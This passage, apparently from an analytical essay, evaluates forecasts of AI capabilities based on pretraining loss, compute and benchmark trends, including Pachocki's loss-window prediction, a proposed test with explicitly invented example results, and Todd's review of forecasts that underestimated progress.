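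This makes the forecast less informative but does not refute it, because the forecast is an upper bound and reinforcement learning is one way to succeed with less compute. Most of Anthropic's recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, a billionth of the middle estimate. Better algorithms since 2022 explain part of that gap, because the forecast assumed Chinchilla's methods. Even so, AI systems are already doing original work in mathematics, which few people would have expected from models whose ordinary writing a trained judge could probably still recognise as AI-written.

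Researchers can at least test parts of the approach. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a human wrote it, and comparing their performance with an ideal judge's. This would measure the slowdown and show whether it is constant, as the formula requires. They also suggested applying the method to chess and Go, where the compute needed to match humans is already known. Neither experiment would show how long the text must be for transformative AI, which is the most uncertain input.

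### Which abilities appear at which loss

When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the axis of pretraining loss.

Read literally, Yudkowsky's remark describes a task that outsiders could not do, because they had never seen losses on OpenAI's private code. OpenAI's researchers had those losses but have not published any such predictions. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model's development, records one of them saying that test loss is predictable but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The HumanEval forecasts are a partial exception to the remark because they predicted scores on a named task, though smaller models could already do that task some of the time.

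According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models' pretraining loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, 0.032 above the top of that window. How soon OpenAI reaches it depends on which past rate of decline continues.

| Assumed fall in loss per year | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
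| 0.156, Cotra and Denain's slope since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.040, the average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.022, Cotra and Denain's earlier slope | May 2028 | April 2029 |

These dates are straight-line extrapolations from the internal model, and none comes from OpenAI. A released product would probably reach the window later.

The prediction, as worded, would be hard to prove wrong. "Transformative" has no agreed definition here, and AI capabilities have been improving quickly whether or not the loss was falling. Past trends alone make a striking new result likely in 2027, and supporters could attribute it to the loss afterwards, as OpenAI did when it linked a loss of about 0.76 to breakthroughs in mathematics.

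A fair test would start with a list of tasks that current models can't do, published before any model enters the window. Researchers would then give several base models the same post-training and output token limit, so that only the base model differed. The invented results below show how such a test might come out for a set of month-long research projects.

| Outcome | Completed at a loss of 0.76 | At 0.73 | At 0.69 |
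|---|---|---|---|
| The window is special | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| Steady improvement | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| No important change | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The first row would be a clear success, although the researchers would also need a smoother measure to check that strict scoring had not caused the jump. The second would support the weaker claim that lower loss brings valuable abilities, but not the claim that 0.68 to 0.70 is an important range. The third would be a failure, provided the post-training was good enough to bring out the base model's abilities.

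The prediction could also fail if a model with a loss well above 0.70 acquired the listed abilities through better reinforcement learning. Kaplan describes loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which is a narrower use than forecasting what the finished product will do. At a fixed loss, Ivanov's open-weight models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Abilities that need a loss of 0.69 in 2026 might therefore need only 0.72 or 0.75 a few years later, so a prediction about loss levels also needs a date.

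### The direction of recent errors

Most public forecasts of AI abilities extrapolate from earlier benchmark scores or rely on judgement, rather than using loss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

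Researchers did no better at forecasting when AI would solve open math problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Forecasts of task length were closer. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked on track in October. Todd and most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

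Todd gives two reasons for having predicted progress that was too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also had not appreciated that a rise in score from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The S-curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index supports this, since the two steps are worth 0.71 and 0.81 units on its scale, while a rise from 10% to 12% is worth only 0.20.

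While some forecasts were too slow, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than was later measured. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised that to 75%. The 2025 result depends on how the predictions are combined, since averaging them individually instead of by category gives 75%. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, however, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

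These forecasters did not use the link between loss and ability, so their errors don't test it. OpenAI's record, however, gives some idea of how forecasts based on loss would have done. Suppose a forecaster knew every future loss and assumed that capability would keep rising at the same rate per drop in loss as it did from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. They would have predicted a gain of less than one point on Anthropic's capability index from GPT-4o to o3, when the real gain was 22. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they would have predicted almost twice the real gain.

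This example uses one pair of models, and a better forecaster would have added a term for post-training. It suggests that much of the recent surprise came from changes that pretraining loss does not measure.

The table lists the main forecasts by how far each one extrapolated. For forecasts based on compute, this range is the target's compute divided by that of the largest model used to predict it, except in the Direct Approach, where the divisor is Chinchilla's compute.

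| Forecast | Target | Range of extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss | Final loss on OpenAI's code | At least 10,000 times | Accurate, with no numerical error published |
| OpenAI, GPT-4's coding | Average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times | Accurate for most groups, too high for the easiest |
| Meta, Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge score | Almost 4,000 times | Slightly too low |
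| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | Average miss of 2.0 points |
| Owen, average score | BIG-Bench Hard | 10 times | Average miss of 6 points |
| Owen, single tasks | BIG-Bench tasks | 10 times | Average miss of 18 points |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Compute sufficient for transformative AI | About 10¹¹ times, for the middle estimate | Undecided |
| Pachocki | Transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.05 below OpenAI's best model | Not yet tested |
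| Todd, mathematics | FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 16 months | Predicted 32%, reached 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, programming | LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 16 months | Predicted 23%, reached 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, graded by Lifland and Kokotajlo | Pace of progress on many measures | Up to about 15 months | Actual pace 65% to 75% of the forecast |
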